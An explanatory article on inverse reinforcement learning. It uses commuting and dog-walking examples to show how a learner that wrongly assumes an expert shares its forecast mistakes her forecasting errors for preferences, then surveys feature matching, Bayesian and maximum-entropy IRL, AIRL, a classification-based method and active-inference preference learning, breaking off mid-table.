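# Inferring an expert's preferences over predicted futures, and what happens when the inference is wrong

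## What does it mean to learn someone's preferences about the future?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from how they act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a numerical score for outcomes, called the reward, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that score. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the examples of a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should always keep a polite tone. For either task, it is extremely hard to write a reward that a program could never maximise in some unintended way. People can often demonstrate or recognise what they want more easily than they can write it as a formula.

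According to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Rudolf Kálmán posed this question for control systems in 1964, and it was later called structural estimation. Stuart Russell brought it to machine learning in 1998. He asked how to find the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In 2000, Russell and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills from an expert's example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

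Researchers have since used comparisons as well as demonstrations, asking a person to pick the better of two pieces of behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, infers a reward from these comparisons.

### One commute and the terms it needs

A driver leaves home each morning and can either cross a bridge or take a longer road. The longer road always takes 35 minutes. The bridge takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 60 when it is jammed, and she can't tell which until she is on it.

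A *state* is a situation she can be in: at home, on a clear bridge, on a jammed bridge, on the long road, at work. An *action* is something she can do there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A simple example is "at home, always take the long road." The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. If the bridge jams on one morning in ten, taking the bridge leads to a jam with probability 0.1 and to a clear crossing with probability 0.9. A program has a *world model* if it has learned an approximation of these probabilities and uses it to predict.

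The *reward* $r(s,a)$ measures how good it is in itself to take action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the driver cares only about time, so that each minute at the wheel has a reward of −1. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, which is −20 for a clear crossing and −60 for a jammed one. Many models also *discount* later rewards, making them count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per minute, an hour in a jam counts about as much as 45 undiscounted minutes. For a commute it is simpler to set $\gamma = 1$.

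*Value* adds to the reward everything the person can expect afterwards. The first minute on a clear bridge has a reward of −1, while the value of being there is −20, because nineteen more minutes follow. For an action the usual symbol is $Q$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $P$ stands for the transition dynamics and $V(s')$ for the value of the next state. If there is a jam on one morning in ten, the bridge has a value of −(0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20) = −24, compared with −35 for the long road.

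### How a choice becomes evidence

The *expert* is the person whose preferences a *learner* infers from her actions. The term doesn't imply that she forecasts well. Her recorded trajectories are called *demonstrations*. An *evaluator* instead makes comparisons, usually between *partial trajectories*, which are sequences cut off before their consequences have played out.

Neither kind of evidence contains a reward, so to infer one the learner needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how preferences and predictions produce what people do. For comparisons, this is also called a *choice model*. The most common model assumes that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its worth, and so choose better options more often.

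$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, u(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, u(c'))}$$

The worth $u(c)$ is the $Q$-value when the option is an action, and usually the return when it is a trajectory. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that choices are uniformly random when $\beta = 0$ and approach optimality as $\beta$ grows. Between two options, only the difference in worth matters. If the driver expects 52 minutes on the bridge and 35 on the long road, and $\beta$ is 0.1 per minute, she takes the long road on about 85 per cent of mornings.

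*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a person who perceives the worth of each option with a random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, we can derive exactly this rule. Economists call it the multinomial logit model, and with only two options it is the Bradley–Terry model.

A well-known problem with the rule is that the odds between two options never depend on what other options are available. Suppose a map lists two bridge routes that differ only in the last street. The rule treats them as separate options, so the predicted share of mornings on the long road drops from 85 to 73 per cent, though nothing that matters to the driver has changed. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how researchers model travel decisions, lists several corrections for overlapping routes. *Beyond Preferences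 in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that inferring human preferences accurately requires richer models of limited rationality. Despite this sort of criticism, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls the simple rule the standard model of human decision-making.

The learner infers the reward from a choice by using the rule in reverse. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out a version in which the learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability that the rule gives to the observed choice under that reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Most practical algorithms approximate this calculation.

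### A preference acting on a prediction

The value of an action, $Q$, depends on a forecast, $P$. The driver chooses her actions using the $P$ she believes.

Suppose she thinks that the bridge jams on four mornings in five. She then expects the bridge to take 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 minutes, so she takes the 35-minute long road to save 17. In fact, the bridge jams on one morning in ten, and the average crossing takes 24 minutes. A learner with good traffic data uses the correct probability, 0.1, and assumes that she does too. By its estimate, she turns down a 24-minute trip for a 35-minute one every day. She would not do that if she cared only about travel time, so the learner concludes that she likes the long road enough to accept 11 extra minutes of travel.

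More generally, if she thinks the probability of a jam is $p$ and would give up $b$ minutes to be on the long road, she chooses it whenever $35 - b < 20 + 40p$, or equivalently $b > 15 - 40p$. At $p = 0.1$, her choice implies that she would give up more than 11 minutes to be on the long road. At $p = 0.8$, it implies only that $b$ is above −17, so she may dislike the long road quite a bit and still take it. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell these cases apart.

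A Boltzmann-rational model makes the error larger. Suppose the learner is given $\beta = 0.1$ and observes her taking the long road on 85 per cent of mornings. With a 24-minute forecast, it needs $b = 28$ to reproduce that frequency. This is the difference between the 52 minutes she expects and the 24 the learner attributes to her, so the learner has mistaken her whole forecasting error for a preference. A navigation system that acts on this will always send her by the long road, even on mornings when it has confirmed that the bridge is clear, since 35 − 28 is less than 20. Because she never crosses the bridge, she never finds out that it is usually empty.

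The example has four ingredients that are easy to run together:

| | In the example |
|---|---|
| What the expert predicts | A jam with probability 0.8, so 52 minutes by the bridge |
| What the learner predicts | A jam with probability 0.1, so 24 minutes |
| What happens | A jam on one morning in ten, 24 minutes on average |
| What the expert wants | As few minutes at the wheel as possible |

The learner forecasts the traffic correctly but wrongly assumes that the driver shares its forecast. This is *misspecification*, in which the learner's behavioural model differs from how the person chooses. The result is a *mismatch*, a difference between the inferred preference and the *true preference* that changes which policy is best. If the learner had wrongly inferred a liking worth five minutes, that would be an error but not a mismatch, because the bridge would still win by 30 to 24.

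Skalse and Abate studied misspecification in general, asking when a learner that assumes the wrong link between reward and policy still finds an acceptable reward. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates some kinds of error fairly well, but none of the three standard behavioural models they examined is robust to wrong transition dynamics. A learner makes this error when it treats a driver's belief of 0.8 as 0.1.

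Comparisons have the same problem. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider an evaluator who cares only about winning and has to choose between two fragments of a chess game. The choice will depend on how the evaluator thinks play would continue from the last position of each fragment.

Economists had encountered this problem well before. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, who combine two sets of preferences (selfish or strongly fair-minded) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. A selfish proposer who thinks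 that even tiny offers have a 50% chance of being accepted does best by offering a quarter. The other two selfish types offer half, only because they think a smaller offer is too risky. Two of the fair-minded types also offer half, and the third offers two-thirds. Since two selfish types and two fair-minded types all offer half, that offer alone doesn't show which preferences a proposer has.

Economists usually dealt with this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, as the learner does with the driver. Manski considers this assumption generally "hopelessly optimistic", because ordinary people trying to learn the odds are as limited by their data as the economists who study them. He recommends asking people for their probabilities. The learner could have found out the driver's 0.8 by asking one question about the bridge.

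Like her, real drivers seem to misjudge journey times. In *Network Structure and Travel Time Perception*, commuters reported trips averaging 24.76 minutes, while the measured average was 16.00. The reported times were calculated from the departure and arrival times people gave, so rounding may explain part of the gap. In *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information*, participants' estimates of travel time were on average 38 per cent accurate before a set of test drives and 62 per cent accurate afterwards. Experience helped but left a good deal of error, and a driver who avoids the bridge doesn't get that experience.

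*Do People Use the Shortest Path?* cites research showing that drivers care about tolls, stops, reliability, traffic lights and scenery as well as speed. A driver could like the long road enough to give up 11 minutes for it, so a learner can't rule that out. Tran and colleagues give six explanations for a traveller who avoids a tolled road, including a school deadline, incomplete information and a gap in the GPS record, and warn that a flexible enough reward model can fit all six.

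### Why not copy the driver?

These difficulties arise from trying to infer the preferences and beliefs behind the expert's actions. A learner could instead copy the actions, without any theory of what the expert believes, by training a policy to do in each state what the expert did there. This is called *behavioural cloning*.

Cloning an expert's behavior works less well when the situation changes. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track when the car has to work on city streets. A clone has no demonstrations to copy in states the expert never visited. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) models a clone that acts at random in those states, and finds that it can behave quite meaninglessly in a new environment. A learner that has inferred the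 expert's reward can use it to make a new plan in the new environment.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) say only that a reward transfers "in principle", because demonstrations under a single set of dynamics usually leave part of it undetermined. Their method chooses the conditions under which the expert demonstrates, and it learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. Their main analysis assumes that the expert acts optimally under any dynamics. The driver doesn't act optimally, and for such experts their guarantees include an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

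A second advantage of inferring preferences is that the learner may do better than the expert. A clone of the driver would always take the long road. A learner that correctly inferred that she only wants to save time, and that had information about the bridge, would send her across it and save her an average of 11 minutes a day. But it would have to treat her choice of the long road as a mistake, so it needs some basis for distinguishing her mistakes from her tastes.

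If the learner infers the wrong preference, the error carries over to new situations along with the reward. Suppose the city opens a tunnel that takes 15 minutes. The clone has no examples of tunnel trips to copy. A learner with the expert's true preference uses the tunnel immediately. A learner that wrongly infers she likes the long road enough to offset 28 minutes of driving scores that road at 35 − 28 = 7, which beats the tunnel's 15, so it keeps her on the long road.

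*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a reward learned from 110 million trips on a road network with about 200 million states. One practical reason for learning a reward was that a single set of numbers serves every destination, while a policy would need separate entries for each. The learned reward exactly matched about 50 per cent of the routes people drove, compared with about 43 per cent for travel times plus hand-tuned penalties. This measures agreement with what people drove, so it cannot distinguish a driver's preference from a mistaken forecast. The model uses the map's own predicted travel times, so a driver who avoided a road because they wrongly expected a jam would look like one who dislikes the road. According to the paper, the system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

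In one of its examples, from Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers went through anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which cancelled the map's error and improved the routes. But the reward only compensates for a fault in the map. If someone corrected the map and left the reward in place, the system would start sending people through the gate for no reason.

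## How are preferences recovered from an expert's actions?

In most methods of inverse reinforcement learning, the learner guesses a reward, works out how someone with that reward would behave, compares the result with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and repeats. To work out the behaviour, the learner has to predict where each action leads, which requires the transition dynamics. Nearly all the methods assume that the expert uses the same dynamics to make her own predictions.

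### Matching features

A learner can do as well as an expert without ever finding out the expert's reward, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The features $\phi(s)$ are facts about a state, such as which lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something. The weights $w$ are the expert's preferences, which the learner doesn't know. For any policy $\pi$, the learner can add up how much of each feature to expect:

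$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature totals have the same value for any weights, so the learner only has to match the expert's totals, which it can estimate from demonstrations.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights that maximise the expert's lead over that policy, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds the new policy to a collection. In each later round, the weights must favour the expert over every policy collected so far. The search stops when no weights of length one or less give the expert a lead of more than a small number $\epsilon$. The learner can then mix the collected policies, picking one at random at the start of each run, so that the mixture's value is within $\epsilon$ of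 the expert's. While the expert's totals come from data, each new policy's totals are predictions whose accuracy depends on the dynamics used to compute them.

In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. The weights mostly made sense. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the "nice" style and +0.23 for the "nasty" style, which was to hit as many cars as possible. But when the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, it gave collisions a very small positive weight, 0.009, even though that style didn't call for hitting anyone. Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

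Their guarantee is also limited by how well the expert acts. A learner that matches the totals of the driver who avoids the bridge will take the long road every morning, as a clone would.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give every possible reward a probability instead of settling on one set of weights. They describe a small world of four states in which at least three quite different rewards explain the same behaviour, each placing the high value on a different state. Picking one would hide the fact that we can't tell from the data which is correct.

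Their behavioural model is the Boltzmann rule from the previous section, applied to single actions. It scores an action by $Q^*(s,a,R)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, if the reward is $R$. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward and updates it on all the observed actions. The prior can express what we know about the task. If most states probably have no reward, a prior with a sharp peak at zero is suitable. With one such prior and an optimal expert whose policy is fully specified, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's original algorithm finds.

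There are far too many rewards to check one by one, so the algorithm takes a random walk among them and visits each roughly in proportion to its probability. At each step, it uses the dynamics to compute the $Q$-values for a new reward.

The learner can choose a policy by planning for the average of all the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities. For a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the reward, so the policy that is best for the average reward is also best on average across the candidates. In tests on random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, this approach came closer than Ng and Russell's algorithm to both the true reward and the best policy. However, the experts were simulated, and the learner had the true dynamics of the worlds they acted in. The probabilities express uncertainty about the reward but not the dynamics, so a learner with the wrong dynamics can become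 very confident in a wrong reward.

### Maximum entropy

Many different policies can produce the same feature totals, so feature matching alone doesn't determine which one to choose. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still matches the expert's totals. Any other choice would assume preferences for which the features give no evidence. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths.

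They tested the path model on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. Choosing the fastest roads gave 72.4 per cent, and a version of Ramachandran and Amir's action model gave 77.3. The gap between the path and action models is small, but they assign probability differently. Suppose that three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn. The action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the third route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each, whereas the path model gives each route a third.

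The path model can infer the wrong preferences when outcomes are random. Its simple extension multiplies the weight of each path by the probability of the random events along it. Suppose the driver expects a jam with probability 0.8, and the learner knows this. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bridge has a weight of $0.2e^{-2} + 0.8e^{-6} \approx 0.0290$ and the long road has $e^{-3.5} \approx 0.0302$. The model predicts that she takes the long road on 51 per cent of mornings, while the Boltzmann rule applied to her expected times predicts 85 per cent. The model can match 85 per cent only by adding a preference for the long road worth about 17 minutes of travel time, which she does not have.

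This happens because the model treats people as if they could partly choose their luck. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of a shortcut that leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 or a loss of 100. The model values the shortcut as if a person could secure the good outcome for a fixed deduction of $\log 2$ from the reward, so it can predict that people will take a terrible gamble.

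Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the randomness in the expert's actions, given what she knows when she takes them. The policy that results satisfies the *soft Bellman equations*:

$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

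The first equation defines $Q$ as in the previous section, but with a reward that depends on unknown weights $\theta$. The second replaces the value of the best action with a "soft" maximum, which is a little higher than the best action's value when there are good alternatives. For example, two actions worth 10 each give a state a value of about 10.7. In the example of the three routes, the shared turn is therefore worth $\log 2$ more than the route that stands alone, and the expert takes the shared turn two-thirds of the time, as the path model predicts. The third equation is the Boltzmann rule, with rewards scaled so that $\beta = 1$. A learner solves the equations by working backwards from the end of the task.

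To find the weights, the learner maximises the probability of the demonstrations. If the reward is linear in the features, the slope of the log-likelihood has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The gradient is the expert's feature totals minus those the learner predicts under its current guess. If the expert has more of some feature than predicted, the learner raises that feature's weight. At the maximum, the totals match, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition.

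In the driver's case, suppose that the learner is given the value she puts on saving a minute, 0.1, and has only one weight to find, for being on the long road. It uses the correct jam probability, 0.1, and assumes that she does too. Starting from a weight of zero, it predicts that she takes the long road on $1/(1+e^{1.1})$, or 25 per cent, of mornings. She takes it on 85 per cent, so the slope is 0.60 and the weight increases. The slope reaches zero at a weight of 2.8. This is the liking worth 28 minutes described earlier, which she doesn't have, although the calculation contains no error.

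The reason is that $P$ describes both the world in which the expert acts and what she expects when she plans. For the driver these are different numbers, 0.1 and 0.8, but the equations allow only one. Ziebart and colleagues take the dynamics as given and prove that, under this assumption, their policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss, of any policy consistent with the expert's feature totals. They also tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of hovering. When they planned with the learned costs, the helicopter hovered at least as well as in the demonstrations. An earlier method, which looked for costs under which the demonstrations were optimal, did poorly.

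Forecasts matter even when the learner doesn't see the expert act. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) gave a learner only the state of a room after a person, Alice, had moved around in it. A vase in the middle was still intact. The learner could predict that walking straight across would have broken it, so it inferred that Alice cared about the vase. In another room, the vase was far from any sensible route to her goal. Alice would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the learner gave it a weight near zero, and a robot using that weight broke it on the way to a different goal. Shah and colleagues explain that without knowing the dynamics, it is hard to tell whether people brought about a feature of the room.

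### What an 88 per cent habit reveals

We can calculate how much depends on the forecast from a single choice. If we divide the soft policy's probabilities for two actions, $V(s)$ cancels, which leaves

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Suppose a woman walks every day, taking the river path 88 per cent of the time and the hill path 12 per cent. The soft $Q$-value of the river path is then higher than that of the hill path by $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 1.99$. The learner can calculate this difference from her choices alone, without knowing the dynamics.

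A neighbour's dog is sometimes out on one path or the other, and the learner wants to know how the expert feels about meeting it. Suppose the paths are otherwise equally pleasant, each walk has at most one meeting, and there is no discounting. If a meeting has reward $R$, the difference in $Q$-value between the paths is $R$ times the difference in the probability of a meeting. The difference in $Q$-value is 1.99, so dividing 1.99 by the difference in probability gives $R$.

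| Chance of the dog by the river | Chance of the dog on the hill | Implied reward for meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.99 / 0.8 ≈ +2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.99 / 0.2 ≈ +10 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.99 / (−0.5) ≈ −4.0 |

With the first set of dynamics she likes the dog, and with the last she goes to the river to avoid it. Her feelings are strongest in the middle row, because when the paths hardly differ, only a large reward can explain a clear habit. All three rewards reproduce the 88 per cent exactly, so watching more walks would make the learner's estimate of that figure more precise but wouldn't help it choose between the rows.

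The choice affects the policy. If the learner plans a walk for her in a new park, a route based on the first reward takes her towards dogs, and one based on the last takes her away from them. To pick the right row, the learner has to know where *she* expects the dog to be, and knowing the dog's actual location only helps if she knows it too.

### Imitation by fooling a classifier

Re-solving the soft Bellman equations after every guess is practical for a small grid or a road map, but much harder for a robot with many joints, whose dynamics nobody can write out as a table. Adversarial imitation avoids this problem with an idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces imitations and another, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish them from real examples.

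In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied adversarial training to behaviour in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The discriminator estimates whether each state-action pair came from the expert or the learner. The learner's policy gets a reward for pairs the discriminator classifies as the expert's, and the two train in alternation. The idea was already present in feature matching. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for weights that separate the expert from every policy so far, and Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes those weights as a classifier that need not correspond to the expert's real reward.

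If GAIL works perfectly, the learner's policy becomes identical to the expert's. The discriminator's best output is then one half for every state-action pair. Because it no longer scores any pair above another, GAIL recovers the expert's policy but not a usable reward.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, gets more out of the same contest by fixing the form of the discriminator:

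$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The learner's policy $\pi$ is known, so the discriminator only has to learn $f$. When training succeeds, $D$ is again one half everywhere, but this now means that $\exp f(s,a)$ equals the expert's probability of taking action $a$. So $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's policy, which by the third soft Bellman equation is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the soft *advantage*.

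An advantage differs from a reward because it already includes the expert's predictions. For the woman on her walks, $f$ is $\ln 0.88 \approx -0.13$ for the river and $\ln 0.12 \approx -2.12$ for the hill. These values are the same in every row of the table and contain no information about the dog.

To separate the reward from the predictions, AIRL writes $f$ as $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ is meant to learn the reward and $h$ the value. Gleave and Toyer prove that $g$ equals the true reward, up to a constant, under demanding conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action in a given state must always have the same outcome, and training must reach the global optimum, which AIRL doesn't guarantee. Chains of links must also connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state. A grid on which every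 move goes to a neighbouring square fails this test. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, all the squares reachable in one step from a given square have the same colour, so no chain joins a white square to a black one. Adding an action for staying put solves the problem. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard simulated robots and Atari games meet the linking condition.

Neither GAIL nor AIRL needs an explicit model of the dynamics. The learner runs its policy in the environment or a simulator and uses the resulting transitions instead of predictions. However, AIRL's proof still assumes that the expert's policy is soft-optimal for that same environment.

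### Classification and a few regressions

AIRL estimates the logarithm of the expert's policy through adversarial training, which is long and often unstable. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict the expert's action from the state, estimates the same quantity directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds a complete method on this observation.

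Suppose we set the reward to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. The exponentials of these rewards sum to one in every state, so a soft value of zero everywhere solves the second equation. Future value then has no effect on the choice of action, and the soft-optimal policy is exactly $\pi$. This reward fits the expert perfectly but doesn't explain her behavior, because it only restates her action probabilities as preferences.

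Every other reward that fits equally well differs from this one by $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$, where $c$ can be any bounded function of the state. To select one, the analyst has to add information. In this method, the analyst supplies a reference policy $\mu$ and a number $g(s)$ for each state, and requires the reward in each state to average $g(s)$ when actions are drawn from $\mu$. Economists have long done something similar by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero, as John Rust did in his 1987 study of when to replace bus engines.

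The calculation then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the demonstrations to estimate $u(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Solve $Q(s,a) = u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')\right]$ by running a regression repeatedly, each time using the latest estimate of $Q$ on the right-hand side.
3. Set the reward to $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') + g(s)$.

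This procedure does not require guessing a reward and planning again. Because $\mu$ is fixed in advance, the equation in the second step is linear and contains no hard or soft maximum. The dynamics enter at this step, through the next states $s'$ recorded in the data.

In the dog example, even if we know how much the woman values a meeting, the sign of her inferred preference for the river path still depends on the forecast. Suppose she has told us that a meeting is worth 5 to her, and we set the reward for choosing the hill path to zero. We can then infer her reward for the river path itself. With the dynamics in the first row of the table, it is 1.99 − 0.8 × 5, or about −2.0, which means she dislikes the river path but takes it for the chance to meet the dog. With those in the last row, it is 1.99 + 0.5 × 5, or about +4.5, which means she likes the river path enough to accept a lower chance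 of meeting the dog.

In simulations, the method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on a single reference action with a known reward. Both started from the same AIRL estimate of the policy. With 200 trajectories in which the reference action was rare, the method's mean squared error was 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. The gap widened as the number of actions grew, and with 40 actions DeepPQR's error was above 4 while the new method's stayed below 0.5. These tests used a synthetic environment where each action had a predictable outcome, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works with people.

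The same work shows that exact recovery is often unnecessary. If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits the expert's actions gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so even the empty reward $\log \pi$ can be used to compare them. The choice among rewards matters when the learner has to plan under new dynamics, which is one of the main reasons to infer a reward.

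The first step also implies that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability has a reward that explains it exactly, whichever forecast the learner attributes to the expert. The learner therefore can't tell from the quality of the fit that it has attributed the wrong forecast.

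## Can preferences be learned as a forecast of what the expert will see next?

The methods in the previous section explain an expert's actions with a reward and a forecast. A learner can instead train a model to predict what the expert will see next, and assume she prefers the observations to which the model assigns high probability. This idea comes from active inference, a theory from cognitive science in which a brain perceives and acts by minimising prediction error.

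### Acting to see what one prefers

An active inference agent has a world model that relates its observations to hidden states, which it can't see. It updates its belief about the hidden state with each new observation. The agent also has a *prior preference* $\tilde p(o)$, a probability distribution that gives higher probability to observations it prefers, and it picks actions whose predicted observations fit that distribution.

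According to the tutorial *Active inference* (2019), a utility $U(o)$ for each observation corresponds to a prior preference proportional to $\exp U(o)$, the same exponential as in the Boltzmann rule. In the tutorial's main example, an agent crosses a frozen lake of nine squares to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. The frisbee has a log-preference of 4 and the hole has −4, so under $\tilde p$ the frisbee is $e^8$ (about 3,000) times as probable as the hole.

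The agent compares actions by their *expected free energy*, which it tries to make as low as possible. For a single step it is

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s' \mid s,a) - \log q(s' \mid o') - \log \tilde p(o')\right]$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the agent's belief about the next state before it observes anything, and $q(s' \mid o')$ is its belief afterwards. Reversing the sign gives two terms to maximise:

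$$-G(s,a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \tilde p(o')\right]}_{\text{preference}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(s' \mid o') - \log p(s' \mid s,a)\right]}_{\text{information}}$$

The information term measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that a bridge is jammed, and a road sign shows whether it is. Reading the sign raises the probability the agent gives to the true state from 0.5 to 1, an information gain of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The agent will make a detour to read the sign if doing so lowers the preference term by less than 0.69.

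If the agent can see its state directly, the two terms combine into the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what it predicts and what it prefers:

$$G(s,a) = \sum_{o'} p(o' \mid s,a) \log \frac{p(o' \mid s,a)}{\tilde p(o')}$$

This is zero only if the agent expects to see each observation exactly as often as $\tilde p$ specifies.

### A value with its sign reversed

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, add up expected free energy over all future steps. They show that under the best policy the total satisfies

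$$-G^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[R + \big(-G^*(s')\big)\right], \qquad R = \log \tilde p(o') + \log \frac{q(s' \mid o')}{p(s' \mid s,a)}$$

This has the same form as the equation for the optimal value in ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, with $R$ as the reward and $-G^*$ as the value. An agent can therefore minimise expected free energy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm instead of scoring every possible sequence of actions. With four actions and fifteen steps, there are about a billion such sequences.

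The tutorial's experiments also show how close the two frameworks are. When the researchers turned a reward of 100 for the frisbee and −100 for the hole into matching prior preferences, the active inference agent scored 99.5 out of 100 on average, while a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with the original rewards scored 99.8. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) points out that choosing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Active inference therefore has the same difficulty that led to inverse reinforcement learning, since somebody still has to supply $\tilde p$.

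### Learning the preference from an expert

Researchers often set $\tilde p$ by hand, as a bell curve centred on the goal. This works badly in MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. The car must first back away from the goal to gain speed, and a preference centred on the goal penalises it for doing so. Shin and colleagues instead learn a preference for the next observation given the current one, $\tilde p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t)$, which can favour reversing at one moment and driving forward at another. The method has three steps:

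1. Train a network on pairs of successive observations from the expert to estimate $\tilde p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t)$. This requires neither the expert's actions nor any rewards.
2. Let the learner act, and compute $R$ after each step from the new observation.
3. Train a value network on these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning, and improve the learner's world model with the same experience.

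They tested the method on MountainCar, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm). They trained the preference on 5,000 pairs of observations and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table compares the full method with several alternatives.

| Alternative | MountainCar | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set goal preference | Learned very little | Learned more slowly | Not tested |
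| No expert data when training the value network and world model | Worse | Marginally better | Worse |
| No information term | Similar | Faster at first | Similar |
| Behavioural cloning | Similar | Better | Similar |
| Maximum entropy | Worse | Worse | Failed to learn |

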